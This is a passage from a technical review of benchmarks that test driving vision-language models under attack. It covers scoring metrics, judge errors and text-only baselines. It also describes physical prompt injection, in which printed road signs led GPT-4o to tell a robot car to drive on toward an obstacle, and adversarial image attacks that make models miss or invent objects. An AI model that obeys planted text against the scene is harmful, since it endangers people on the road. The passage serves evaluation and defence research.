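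GPT-4o's result is harder to reconcile with SCAM, where it was the most robust large model. Burbano and colleagues suggest that it is easier to mislead here because it reads text better. The task probably matters too. A capable model can work out that a word on a note is irrelevant to identifying the object beside it, but text by the road is often relevant to what a car should do. Burbano and colleagues also used a search to find their signs, while SCAM's words were just unrelated to the object. SCAM's encouraging result for large models may therefore not hold for planning questions.

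They repeated the test with printed signs and a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4 percent of cases without a sign and in 88 or 93 percent with one, depending on the arrangement. In one example, the model mentioned the risk of a collision in its written reasoning, then recommended moving forward because of the sign. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in ten models, in simulation and on a real ground vehicle.

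The main change since 2024 is in the evidence. Early results showed that small open models changed their answers when images were edited, and later ones include targeted decisions, printed signs and stronger models. But GPT-4o was released in 2024, and its driving results don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

### When misleading text makes an item invalid

As with patches, a person must still be able to give the reference answer from the altered image, so text that covers a traffic light makes the item invalid. Text that resembles an instruction drivers should follow can also invalidate an item, even if it covers nothing.

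Suppose an image shows an open road, and the reference answer is to continue straight ahead. Someone then adds a temporary-looking sign that announces a closure and directs traffic to the right. Many careful drivers would turn right, since real closures look like this too. A benchmark that still counts "continue" as correct would penalise the model for a sensible answer. An advertisement that mentions turning would be a fairer test, because drivers know they don't have to obey it. The human check that CADA's patches need would also catch items like the closure sign, provided that several people take part, because their answers would differ.

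*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three driving scenes that contain the same instruction to turn. In one scene the turn avoids a roadblock, in another the sign has nothing to do with the car's route, and in the third the turn leads off a cliff. The wording alone can't determine the right answer, so a model that always obeys signs or always ignores them will get at least one scene wrong.

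A benchmark made only of misleading text would reward models for ignoring all text. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real danger, although they come from image editing and object handling, with driving only as an illustration. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65 percent of the helpful instructions and 8 percent of the misleading ones, while GPT-5 followed 3.7 percent of the helpful ones and none of the misleading ones. GPT-5 would be the safest model if judged only by misleading text, but it rarely acted on text in images at all, even though it could read the text well when asked to. A driving benchmark therefore also needs items where following the sign is correct, preferably with the same wording as the misleading ones.

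### Wrong options modelled on driving errors

SCAM's forced choice between an object and a word shows how much a result can depend on the answer options. Benchmark makers can also make a question hard without changing the image, by including wrong options that a model is likely to pick.

Khalili and Smyth (2025) did this in *AutoDrive-QA*, which turns open questions from DriveLM, LingoQA and a third dataset, NuScenes-QA, into multiple choice. The original reference answer becomes the correct option. A language model writes wrong options based on five kinds of mistake:

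- misconceptions about driving, such as a false belief about a traffic rule;
- conclusions that contradict the facts of the scene;
- misread sensor input, such as the wrong colour for a light;
- errors in counting or calculation;
- answers that exploit an ambiguity in the question.

The model under test then sees four options in random order and picks one, so scoring doesn't require judging free text. A wrong choice hints at what went wrong but doesn't prove it, since a model that picks the option with the wrong light colour may have misread the light or guessed.

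Compared with wrong options written without these categories, the full method lowered accuracy from 58.4 to 51.6 percent on perception, from 49.0 to 39.7 percent on prediction and from 51.0 to 43.5 percent on planning. Some of that drop may not reflect real mistakes, because an option that exploits an ambiguous question may be correct under a reasonable reading.

An invented example shows what good options can and can't do. A car is waiting at a red light with an empty road ahead, and the question is what it should do next:

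| Option | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wait, because the light is red. | Wait, because the light is red. |
| Wrong | Drive along the pavement. | Drive on, because the light is green. |
| Wrong | Reverse to the last junction. | Drive on, because a red light only applies when other cars are near. |
| Wrong | Switch off the engine and get out. | Drive on, because the light is red and the road is clear. |

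Anyone can solve the easy set without the image, so no attack on the traffic light could lower the score. The hard set is better, but two of its wrong options contradict traffic law whatever the picture shows, so they test knowledge of the rules. A model that knows the rules can rule out both and has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly between "red" and "green" without the image. A model that always chooses the most cautious option would be right every time. To prevent that, the benchmark needs a matching scene with a green light and the same options, where waiting is wrong.

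### How options change apparent skill

Suppose a model sees the answer in a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest, with a probability $g$ of guessing correctly. Its accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = k + (1-k)g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

GPT-4V, the best model in *AutoDrive-QA*, scored up to 69.8 percent. If the wording didn't help it rule out any options, its chance of guessing correctly was $g = 0.25$, and it got the answer from the image in about 60 percent of the items. If the wording usually let it rule out two options, then $g = 0.5$ and the share was about 40 percent.

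The same uncertainty affects attacks. If an attack halves $k$, accuracy falls by about 22 points with $g = 0.25$ but only about 10 with $g = 0.5$. Weak wrong answers can make a model look both more skilled and more robust than it is. The formula is a simplification, because a misled model may confidently pick a wrong answer and score below chance.

Options can also leak the answer in ways that people don't notice. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, had Gemini 2.5 write both the correct and the wrong options for four-way questions about how another road user was moving. They found no obvious giveaways when they checked a sample by hand. Yet a small model that they trained on these questions answered 91.9 percent of one group of test items correctly with the video blanked out, 66.9 points above chance, because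 it had learned to recognise the style of the correct option.

They then took the wrong options from the true answers to other items, so all four options had the same origin. Without the video, a model trained on the new questions scored 27.9 percent, 2.9 points above chance. With the video it scored 75.7 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for the model trained and tested on the old questions. The lower score is more believable. A better training procedure later raised it to 92.1 percent without bringing the leak back. This was one small model and one narrow task, so other benchmarks may leak less. But Khalili and Smyth found that training a LLaVA model improved its accuracy by about six points, and some of that gain could also come from learning how the language model phrases wrong answers.

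Zeng, Wu and colleagues also borrow wrong options from other videos in *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (2025). They choose the ones closest in length to the correct answer and ask each question several times with the correct answer in a different position, so that always picking the longest or the first option doesn't help. Borrowing works well when the possible answers exclude each other, as "turning left" and "going straight" do. It is riskier for planning questions, since "slow down and watch the pedestrian" may be wrong in one scene but right or merely overcautious in another, so someone still has to check each borrowed option against the scene.

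## Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score, because a program only has to compare two letters. But LingoQA and the Dolphins benchmark ask for free text, and DriveLM mixes several kinds of question. Researchers therefore use four kinds of score, and they often average them:

| Score | What it compares | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact choice | The option the model picked and the correct option | Right or wrong |
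| Object matching | The objects the model listed and those in the reference | The degree of agreement between the lists |
| Word overlap | The words of the answer and the words of the reference | A similarity score |
| Judge model | The answer and the reference, usually with the question | A grade or a probability of being correct |

None of these methods uses the image, so a mistake in the reference answer affects all of them. They can also give conflicting results for the same attack. CAD, the attack behind the CADA dataset, roughly halved one of DriveLM's scores and left another unchanged.

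### Choices and lists of objects

In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue for closed questions. They object that word-overlap scores agree poorly with human judgement, and that ChatGPT's ratings depend on the position and style of an answer and vary between runs. Most of the 12,000 questions in their benchmark, VLADBench, come with 4 to 10 options. Besides accuracy, they measure how often a model answers in the requested form. Adversarial benchmarks need this measure too. A model gets no points if noise makes it ramble instead of picking an option, but that is a different failure from choosing "drive on" at a red light.

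*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 6,650 questions about 1,295 unaltered road images, and some of the questions have several correct options. On these, a model gets full credit for selecting exactly the right set, partial credit for selecting only some of the right options, and no credit if it selects any wrong one. This rule discourages selecting every option. It also gives a higher score to a model that identifies one of three hazards than to one that identifies all three and reports a fourth that isn't there, even though the second would probably be safer.

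A model can choose correctly by luck or because it always gives the same answer. Tang and colleagues tested for this with pairs of scenes that look alike. LLaVA 7B chose the correct action for 44.6 percent of the single images but never for both images of a pair, a failure that ordinary accuracy does not show. It must have got exactly one image right in about 89 percent of the pairs, as would happen if it gave both images the same answer and that answer was correct for only one of them.

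Object matching suits questions such as "which objects matter here?". A common formula combines precision $P$, the share of the listed objects that are correct, with recall $Q$, the share of the reference objects that the model listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

If the reference has three objects and the model lists four, two of them correctly, then precision is $P = 0.50$, recall is $Q = 0.67$ and $F_1 = 0.57$. The formula gives a parked van the same weight as a child in the road. When an answer must also give each object's position, a small error in the coordinates can make a correctly recognised object count as a miss.

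### Word overlap

Word-overlap scores come from research on translation and image captions. They count n-grams, which are runs of one or more words. BLEU measures the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE measures the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the answer, and METEOR combines the two measures. CIDEr gives less weight to n-grams that are common across the dataset.

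CIDEr, which compares an answer's wording with a reference, can score a wrong answer far above a correct one. In an example from Marcu and colleagues, the reference is "The traffic lights are showing green" and the model answers "The traffic lights are showing red". Five of the six words and four of the five word pairs match, and the CIDEr score is 329, even though the answer could cause a crash. When the reference was "None" and the model correctly answered that there were no cars driving in its direction, the score was 0.11.

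These scores also reward a model for sounding like the annotators. People who saw only one frame of each LingoQA clip had a BLEU score of 10.6, while Marcu and colleagues' model, trained on LingoQA's style of answer, had 15.0. Yet 81.8 percent of the people's answers were judged correct, against 60.8 percent of the model's. The greater danger for an adversarial benchmark is that an attack can flip one crucial word in an answer and barely lower its score.

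### Judge models

A judge model can recognise that "None" and "there are no cars" mean the same. Marcu and colleagues built one for LingoQA, called Lingo-Judge. It is a small language model that they trained on answers which people had marked as correct or incorrect. It takes in the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and it returns the probability $F$ that the model's answer is correct. Since each LingoQA question has two reference answers, Lingo-Judge runs twice and the higher probability counts:

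$$S = \max\big(F(\text{answer}, \text{reference}_1),\; F(\text{answer}, \text{reference}_2)\big)$$

Taking the maximum avoids penalizing an answer that matches only one annotator's, but it gives a wrong answer two chances to pass.

On held-out answers, Lingo-Judge agreed with the human label 95 percent of the time. A separate result, the Spearman correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, is easy to confuse with this. Marcu and colleagues calculated it from the average scores of 17 systems, two of which were groups of people. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings:

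$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems and $d_k$ is the difference between system $k$'s places in the two rankings. With 17 systems, a coefficient of 0.95 means a typical system is one or two places off. That is a good result for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the judge grades single answers reliably. Even BLEU reached 0.835 on this test, because errors on single answers partly cancel out in an average.

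GPT-4 did about as well, at 0.94, but took between 13 and 50 minutes to grade a test set that Lingo-Judge graded in about ten seconds. In one case, a model named the wrong colour for a traffic light, and GPT-4 gave it credit for noticing the light and for stating its colour accurately. Marcu and colleagues had told GPT-4 to be compassionate and to reward partly correct answers, which may have contributed to the error. Partial credit is poorly suited to driving questions in which one word determines whether the car stops.

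Lingo-Judge is less reliable on unfamiliar styles of answer. Human raters scored FUYU, a general model that writes long answers, at 17.7 percent, while Lingo-Judge scored it at 45.4 percent. The gap was only about three points for short answers from GPT-4V. Marcu and colleagues don't expect the judge to generalise well to new questions either, because its training data used LingoQA's test questions. This may explain why, in the typographic study by Chung and colleagues, it rejected short answers that were identical to the reference.

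### Keeping the reasoning apart from the answer

Many driving VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge may reward a fluent explanation that leads to the wrong action. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues have the model put its reasoning and its chosen option in separate fields, and they score only the option. People or a specially trained model then check the reasoning for nine kinds of error, such as faulty logic, an overlooked brake light or an invented object.

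Tang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind some correct answers. In an adversarial test, checking the reasoning could reveal damage that the answer score doesn't show, for example when a model no longer notices a pedestrian but still stops because of a red light.

The analysis of the reasoning is much less reliable than the score. Tang and colleagues' error-tagging model exactly matched the human labels on 65 percent of 180 test outputs and was plainly wrong on 23 percent. The best general model they tried, Qwen with 72 billion parameters, matched the human labels on about 50 percent. Such labels can show which errors are common over thousands of answers, but they are too unreliable to determine whether an attack succeeded on a given item. Multiple-choice scores may also underestimate models that give good answers in free text.

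### Three measures of the damage

Once every answer has a score, the benchmark's makers still have to express the effect of the attack. Suppose there are $n$ items with right-or-wrong scores. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model answers clean item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be the same for the adversarial version. The two accuracies are

$$A_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i, \qquad A_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$$

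The absolute drop $D$, the relative drop $R$ and the attack success rate $S$ are then

$$D = A_0 - A_1, \qquad R = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-a_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The success rate counts only items that the model first answered correctly, and it is the share of those that the attack turned into errors. An invented example with 100 items shows how the measures can disagree:

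| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean items | 80 | 40 |
| Correct, then wrong | 28 | 12 |
| Wrong, then correct | 8 | 0 |
| Correct on adversarial items | 60 | 28 |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 12 points |
| Relative drop | 25% | 30% |
| Attack success rate | 35% | 30% |

Model B is more robust when measured by the absolute drop and the success rate, but model A is more robust when measured by the relative drop. B's absolute drop is small partly because it started with few correct answers. A's relative drop is smaller because eight of its wrong answers became correct under attack, which offset some of its losses. The success rate does not count such gains. If no wrong answers became correct, the relative drop and the success rate would be equal.

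Answers also change without any attack, because many models choose their words partly at random. If a model answers each item correctly with a probability of 80 percent, independently each time, then on a second run of the same clean questions it would miss 20 percent of the items it first got right. This would count as a "success rate" of 20 percent with no drop in accuracy. A reported success rate therefore needs a comparison with a second run on the clean images.

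### What counts as success in ADVEDM

Many papers define success differently. *ADVEDM* (2025) presents an attack that makes a vision-language model overlook one object in a scene, or perceive one that isn't there, while leaving the rest of the scene intact. The attacker has access to the image encoder but not to the language model behind it. In the driving tests, the attack succeeds if a language model judges that the attacked model made the decision that would be sensible if the object really were missing or present.

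The tests used 100 images from the Dolphins benchmark and 100 from DriveLM-nuScenes, with three general models and the Dolphins model. A separate test on everyday photographs used five general models and asked only for a description. There, success meant that the targeted object disappeared from the description or appeared in it. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Everyday images, description | Dolphins images, decision | DriveLM images, decision |
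|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.9% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| MF-it | 83.1% | 16.5% | 17.3% |
| MF-ii | 85.2% | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| ADVEDM, removing an object | 76.8% | 74.5% | 80.8% |
| ADVEDM, adding an object | 70.2% | 71.5% | 76.3% |

The earlier attacks PGD, MF-it and MF-ii may do as much damage in driving tasks as in their original ones, even though they seem much less effective there. They disrupt the model's view of the whole image, and in one illustration the model describes a road scene as a plate of fruit with a cat nearby. That answer is useless for driving, and a benchmark that compared it with a reference would mark it wrong. *ADVEDM* counts the attack as failed, however, because the model didn't make a valid driving decision.

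This definition makes sense for an attacker who wants the car to do something specific, and a system that recognises nonsense could stop safely. But a rate of 17 percent doesn't mean the model answered the other 83 percent correctly. The rates also seem to be calculated over all 100 images, not just those the model got right at first, since all the driving results for single models are whole percentages.

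With 100 images, the rates are fairly imprecise. The Dolphins model had a success rate of 84 percent for removing objects on its own benchmark, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 76 to 90 percent. That rate is clearly higher than the 18 percent for PGD, but not clearly higher than the 79 percent for adding objects.

### Inside the averages

Wang and colleagues report that CAD lowered DriveLM's final score from 53.55 to 46.32. The final score is the mean of five components, which changed very unequally:

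| Component | Clean | Under CAD | Change | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score (ChatGPT) | 69.77 | 68.87 | −0.90 | 2% |
| Accuracy | 70.00 | 70.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Object matching | 38.31 | 19.58 | −18.73 | 52% |
| Word overlap | 48.16 | 40.86 | −7.30 | 20% |
| Judge score on the word-overlap questions | 41.54 | 32.31 | −9.23 | 26% |
| Mean | 53.55 | 46.32 | −7.23 | 100% |

Object matching accounts for about half of the loss. Its score fell by at least 11 points under every attack that Wang and colleagues tried, including those that hardly changed the judge score. This could mean that DriveLM easily loses track of important objects, which would be dangerous, or the noise may shift the reported positions just enough to prevent a match.

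The fifth component, which Wang and colleagues added to DriveLM's original four, applies a judge to answers that already have a word-overlap score. The fall in this component's score is good evidence that those answers became worse in content as well as in wording. Because these answers are scored twice, their questions count twice in the mean and account for 46 percent of its fall. Without the fifth component, the mean would fall from 56.56 to 49.83. The change in scoring, rather than a change in the model, is probably why DriveLM's clean score was 56.55 in the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues but 53.55 here.

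Accuracy is either 70.00 or 71.43 under each of the eleven attacks. The smallest number of questions that can produce both values is 70, with 49 or 50 correct answers, so the whole difference may come from a single question. Accuracy makes up a fifth of the final score. If there were 70 questions, it would be based on under 2 percent of the 4,076 DriveLM questions in CADA, and one changed answer would move the final score by 0.29 points.

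If accuracy does not change under attack, the model may have given the same answers as before, or its new errors and new correct answers may have cancelled out. It may also have answered these questions from their wording alone. The attack success rate would distinguish the first two cases, but calculating it requires the results for individual items.

Wang and colleagues' results for Dolphins show how a mean can hide changes in individual scores. Under FGSM, one of the simplest attacks, the final score barely changed, from 44.88 on clean images to 44.54. The score for weather questions rose from 51.14 to 71.59, which almost completely offset a fall in the mean for the other five question types from 43.63 to 39.13.

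The attack probably did not make Dolphins better at judging the weather. The noise may have pushed the model towards one stock answer, such as "overcast", that happened to match many reference answers. The 486 video questions average only 81 per type, so repeating one answer could change a type's score considerably. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, since Wang and colleagues averaged three runs and the final scores varied by only about one point.

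CAD's own result on Dolphins is more convincing. Scores on all six question types fell by at least 7.5 points, so no single type accounts for the drop in the mean from 44.88 to 34.67. An average is a fair summary when the scores behind it move together, and readers can check this only if a paper reports those scores.

### Faulty reference answers

All of these scores are valid only if the reference is correct and the image contains enough evidence for it. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a driving model from the Qwen Team, warns that public driving datasets differ in the reliability of their annotations and that many answers come from templates or automated pipelines. The team collected 5.53 million examples from 24 such datasets, including DriveLM and LingoQA, and had a language model rewrite them in a common format. A second model then compared each rewritten answer with the original,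 and the team kept 55.9 percent. Because this check only tested whether the two answers agreed, the rejected examples did not necessarily have faulty references, and an error in the original could pass if the rewriting preserved it.

Marcu and colleagues' experiment with people gives better evidence about answers that an image can't support. When people saw one frame of a clip instead of five, Lingo-Judge accepted 81.8 percent of their answers, down from 96.6 percent. They mistook parked cars for traffic, missed lights that were changing and misjudged the right speed for following another vehicle. For roughly 15 percent of the questions, the reference answer may be right about the scene but impossible to infer from a single image. Turning a video benchmark into single images would therefore make many questions unfair, even if their wording stayed the same.

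Faulty items make attacks look weaker. Suppose a share $w$ of the items have references that the model matches only by luck, equally often with and without the attack. These items contribute nothing to the drop, so

$$D_{\text{observed}} = (1-w)\,D_{\text{sound}}$$

where $D_{\text{sound}}$ is the drop on the sound items. With $w = 0.15$, a drop of 20 points would appear as 17. The attack success rate suffers less, because a model usually gets faulty items wrong at first and they drop out of the calculation. A model trained on the same dataset is an exception, since it may have learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

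### Errors by the judge

A judge model makes two kinds of error. Let $t$ be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a model's true accuracy is $A$, the judge reports

$$A_{\text{reported}} = tA + f(1-A)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for clean and adversarial answers, the reported drop is $t-f$ times the true drop. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.15$, a 20-point drop in accuracy, from 60 to 40 percent, appears as a 16-point drop, from 63 to 47 percent. The attack looks a little weaker than it is, but readers can still compare models.

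The distortion is much worse if the attack changes how the model writes. If $t$ is 0.95, Lingo-Judge's score for FUYU implies that the judge accepted about 35 percent of the wrong answers. Suppose an attack makes a model's answers longer and vaguer, so that $f$ rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The same fall in true accuracy, from 60 to 40 percent, would now appear as a fall from 63 to 59 percent, and a reader would conclude that the model was robust.

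To check whether an automated judge grades more leniently or more severely under attack, researchers can have people grade separate random samples of answers to the clean and adversarial items, then compare those grades with the judge's. A single overall accuracy for the judge doesn't show the direction of any change.

### Repeated runs and the number of scenes

Wang and colleagues ran each question-answering experiment three times, and Tang and colleagues ran theirs twice. Repeating an experiment shows how much the results vary because of randomness in the model or the judge, but not how much they depend on the choice of scenes. More runs on the same images make the result for those images more precise without adding information about other roads.

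Since questions about one scene aren't independent tests, researchers should treat the scene as the unit when they estimate that second kind of uncertainty. If there are $K$ scenes with equally many questions, and $d_s$ is the absolute drop in scene $s$, then the mean drop and its standard error are

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_s d_s, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_s (d_s - D)^2}{K(K-1)}}$$

An approximate 95 percent interval is $D \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. Suppose a test has ten scenes with ten questions each, and the model answers every question correctly on the clean images. The attack makes every answer wrong in two scenes and changes none in the other eight, so the drop is 20 points. Treating the 100 questions as independent gives a margin of about 8 points, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Using the scene as the unit gives a margin of about 26 points, and even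 that is too narrow because there are only ten scenes. The attack clearly worked on two scenes, but this test can't establish how often it would work on others.

Real benchmarks have more scenes, and their questions overlap less. LingoQA's test set has five questions for each of 100 clips. If a model scores 60 percent, the margin of error is 4.3 points if all 500 questions are treated as independent, and 6.4 points if the correlation between results on questions about the same clip is 0.3. For DriveLM, the safest unit to treat as independent is the whole recorded drive, because frames from one drive can show the same street, vehicles and weather.

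## Checking whether the answer depends on the image

Altering an image can't mislead a model that ignores it. Suppose a model answers "keep going straight" to every question about what the car should do, because that is usually right. It will give the same answer under attack, and its score will hardly fall. A small drop can therefore mean that the model sees well or that it doesn't use the image at all. Clean and adversarial scores alone can't separate these cases, as an invented example shows:

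| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 70% | 70% |
| Adversarial images | 66% | 66% |
| Questions without images | 40% | 65% |
| Gain from the clean image | 30 points | 5 points |
| Share of that gain lost under attack | 13% | 80% |

Both models lose four points. Model A needs the image for many of its correct answers and keeps most of them under attack. Model B gets almost all of its score from the wording of the questions, and the attack destroys most of the little that the image adds. With $A_0$ for clean accuracy, $A_1$ for adversarial accuracy and $A_T$ for text-only accuracy, the last row is

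$$L = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0 - A_T}$$

If $L$ is 1, the model scores the same with the adversarial image as with no image. If $L$ is above 1, the model scores lower with the adversarial image than with none, which suggests that the attack supplied false evidence and didn't just erase the true evidence. The ratio becomes unreliable when the original image improves the score only slightly. With 500 questions, model B's five-point gain from the original image is barely larger than its margin of error, so it is safer to report all three scores than $L$ alone.

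Researchers knew about this problem well before driving VLMs existed. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces the finding to a 2017 study by Goyal and co-workers, in which models trained on a popular VQA dataset could answer questions correctly from the text alone. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models still answered 49 to 60 percent of 960 general questions correctly without the image, compared with 57 to 94 percent with it. *DatBench* (2026) reports that models could answer over 70 percent of the questions in its "general" category without the image, including one about the colour of a toilet, for which "white" is a good guess.

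### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to driving. Its benchmark, DriveBench, compares 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption, and text only. The corruptions include snow, fog, darkness, water on the lens, failed cameras, motion blur and heavy compression. In the text-only setting, the models received completely black images.

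DriveBench's 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs all come from 200 moments in DriveLM's recorded drives. Each moment has six camera images, and each image appears once clean and once with each of 15 corruptions, which gives $200 \times 6 \times 16 = 19{,}200$ frames. Only 1,261 of the questions belong to the clean images: 400 on perception, 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on the car's own behaviour. The rest repeat questions for corrupted images or ask about the corruption itself.

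GPT-3.5 served as the judge model and scored answers out of 100 with a separate rubric for each type of question. These are the scores of four of the models, in the order clean / corrupted / text-only:

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
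| DriveLM | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |
| Dolphins | 9.6 / 10.8 / 11.0 | 32.7 / 29.9 / 40.0 | 52.9 / 53.8 / 61.0 | 8.8 / 8.3 / 11.9 |

GPT-4o kept 97 percent of its planning score without the image, and Dolphins' planning score rose by eight points. The questions explain much of this. For example, one question is which actions of the ego vehicle could lead to a collision with a given object, and "speeding up suddenly" is a sensible answer for almost any object. That answer gives the judge no evidence of whether the model used the image.

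Strong noise in CADA did DriveLM little more harm than weak noise, possibly because the model answers many questions from the wording. In DriveBench, it kept 95 percent of its planning score without images but only about half of its perception score, which makes this explanation plausible for planning questions and weaker for perception. The evidence is indirect because the two benchmarks use different questions and scores. DriveBench's frames also come from DriveLM's training data, so the DriveLM model may have seen them before.

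Multiple-choice accuracy removes the judge from the comparison. The perception questions ask whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right:

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

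Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. It scored 50 percent, so about half of the correct answers must be "going ahead". That makes 50 percent a better baseline than the 33 percent expected from guessing, which all the models beat. The best model scored only ten points above it, while people scored 93.3 percent on clean images. GPT-4o had therefore gained little from the image, which is partly why it did no worse without it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose more when the image is removed.

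Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored well below chance on black images, probably because they often declined to choose an option, which is a reasonable response to a black picture. A model that refuses to answer without an image may still guess from the wording when the image is damaged, so its low text-only score would understate how much it can guess. Near-zero scores, such as DriveLM's 4.7 on prediction, may also come from refusals. Telling the model that the image is missing and requiring its best guess would be a better test.

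A question's wording can also provide clues that a benchmark's makers didn't intend. DriveBench questions identify an object by camera and pixel position, for example (480, 520) in the front camera. Xie and colleagues show that Qwen2-VL 7B's answers varied with these coordinates even when it was given no image. An attack on the pixels leaves the coordinates intact, so a model may still use them to answer. Drawing a box around the object in the image removes the need for coordinates in the question.

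### Skewed answers

DriveLM's original behaviour questions are about how the ego vehicle will move, and about 78.6 percent of the correct answers are "going ahead" (also labelled "going straight"). This reflects ordinary driving, but a model can score about 78.6 percent by always giving that answer, without using the image. Training on the same data makes a model more likely to do this.

The skew can also hide a successful attack. Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of the scenes where the car goes ahead and in 50 percent of the others. Its accuracy is

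$$0.786 \times 90\% + 0.214 \times 50\% \approx 81.4\%$$

An attack then makes the model answer "going ahead" every time. Its accuracy falls by less than three points, to 78.6 percent, even though it now misses every turn. In most results tables, a drop this small would look like robustness. Something similar may have happened in the CADA experiments, where DriveLM's accuracy component stayed at 70.00 under attack.

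Balanced accuracy is a remedy that doesn't require new data. It is the average of the accuracies for each correct answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones:

$$A_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} A_c$$

Here $C$ is the number of possible answers and $A_c$ is the accuracy on items whose correct answer is $c$. With four possible answers, the score of the model in the example would fall from 60 to 25 percent. However, a few dozen rare items may determine the result.

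Xie and colleagues instead chose their frames to balance the answers more evenly. They also removed scenes that depended on a faint turn signal, an overlapping vehicle or earlier frames. In the first version of the paper, they describe favouring scenes that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, which may have raised its clean score relative to those of the other models.

### Corruption and confidence

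Corrupting the images in DriveBench barely changed most models' scores but lowered people's. On behaviour questions, people's score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. The corruptions must have hidden useful evidence, so the models' scores probably held steady because the models made little use of it.

The models could often detect that an image was corrupted. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's perception accuracy fell by 8 points on average and LLaVA-NeXT's by almost 20. In some cases, the model responded that the object's movement couldn't be determined from the image, whereas it had answered the question when the corruption wasn't mentioned. LLaVA-1.5 13B correctly identified motion blur and zoom blur about 80 percent of the time when asked what was wrong, but it tended to answer "going ahead" whether or not the image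 was blurred.

Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) provide a more extreme case of a stable score in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*. They report 96 percent accuracy under severe corruption for their entry, which came fourth in the 2025 RoboSense Challenge. But their prompt included a list of the objects in the scene, taken from the dataset's annotations, with each object's position, distance and state, such as "vehicle.moving". They also instructed the model to rely on this list. The system can answer many questions about a badly damaged image because the answer is in the prompt. The competition's rules may allow this, but the score doesn't measure how well the model interprets corrupted images.

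By late 2026, there was better evidence that models do use damaged images, at least on some questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on four sets of driving questions, with images degraded by glare, fog, motion blur and partly covered lenses. On questions from French driving-theory tests, accuracy changed by at most about two points. On NuScenes-QA-mini, which asks more about counting objects and their relations, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 from 42.1 to 29.5 percent, and a drop this large could not happen if the model ignored the image. The driving-theory result is harder to interpret because the paper reports no text-only scores. The questions may depend mostly on knowledge of the rules, or the images may have remained readable.

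Mammen and colleagues also measured whether the models' confidence was justified. Their calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is consistently overconfident, adding the gap to its accuracy gives its average confidence. For Qwen3.5 on NuScenes-QA-mini, that is

$$42.1 + 49.5 = 91.6\% \;\text{(clean)}, \qquad 29.5 + 63.4 = 92.9\% \;\text{(glare)}$$

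The model was right much less often under glare but reported just as much confidence. A car that slowed down whenever its model reported low confidence would get no warning of the drop in accuracy.

Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50 percent, the confidence score is useless for spotting errors. DriveFusionQA, a model trained on driving questions, was 35.3 percent accurate on clean images and 36.3 to 37.7 percent accurate on corrupted ones, a gain small enough to be chance. But its AUROC fell under all four corruptions, from 61.6 percent to between 54.9 and 59.7 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. Adversarial benchmarks could record confidence in the same way, since a confident wrong answer is harder for the rest of the car's software to catch.

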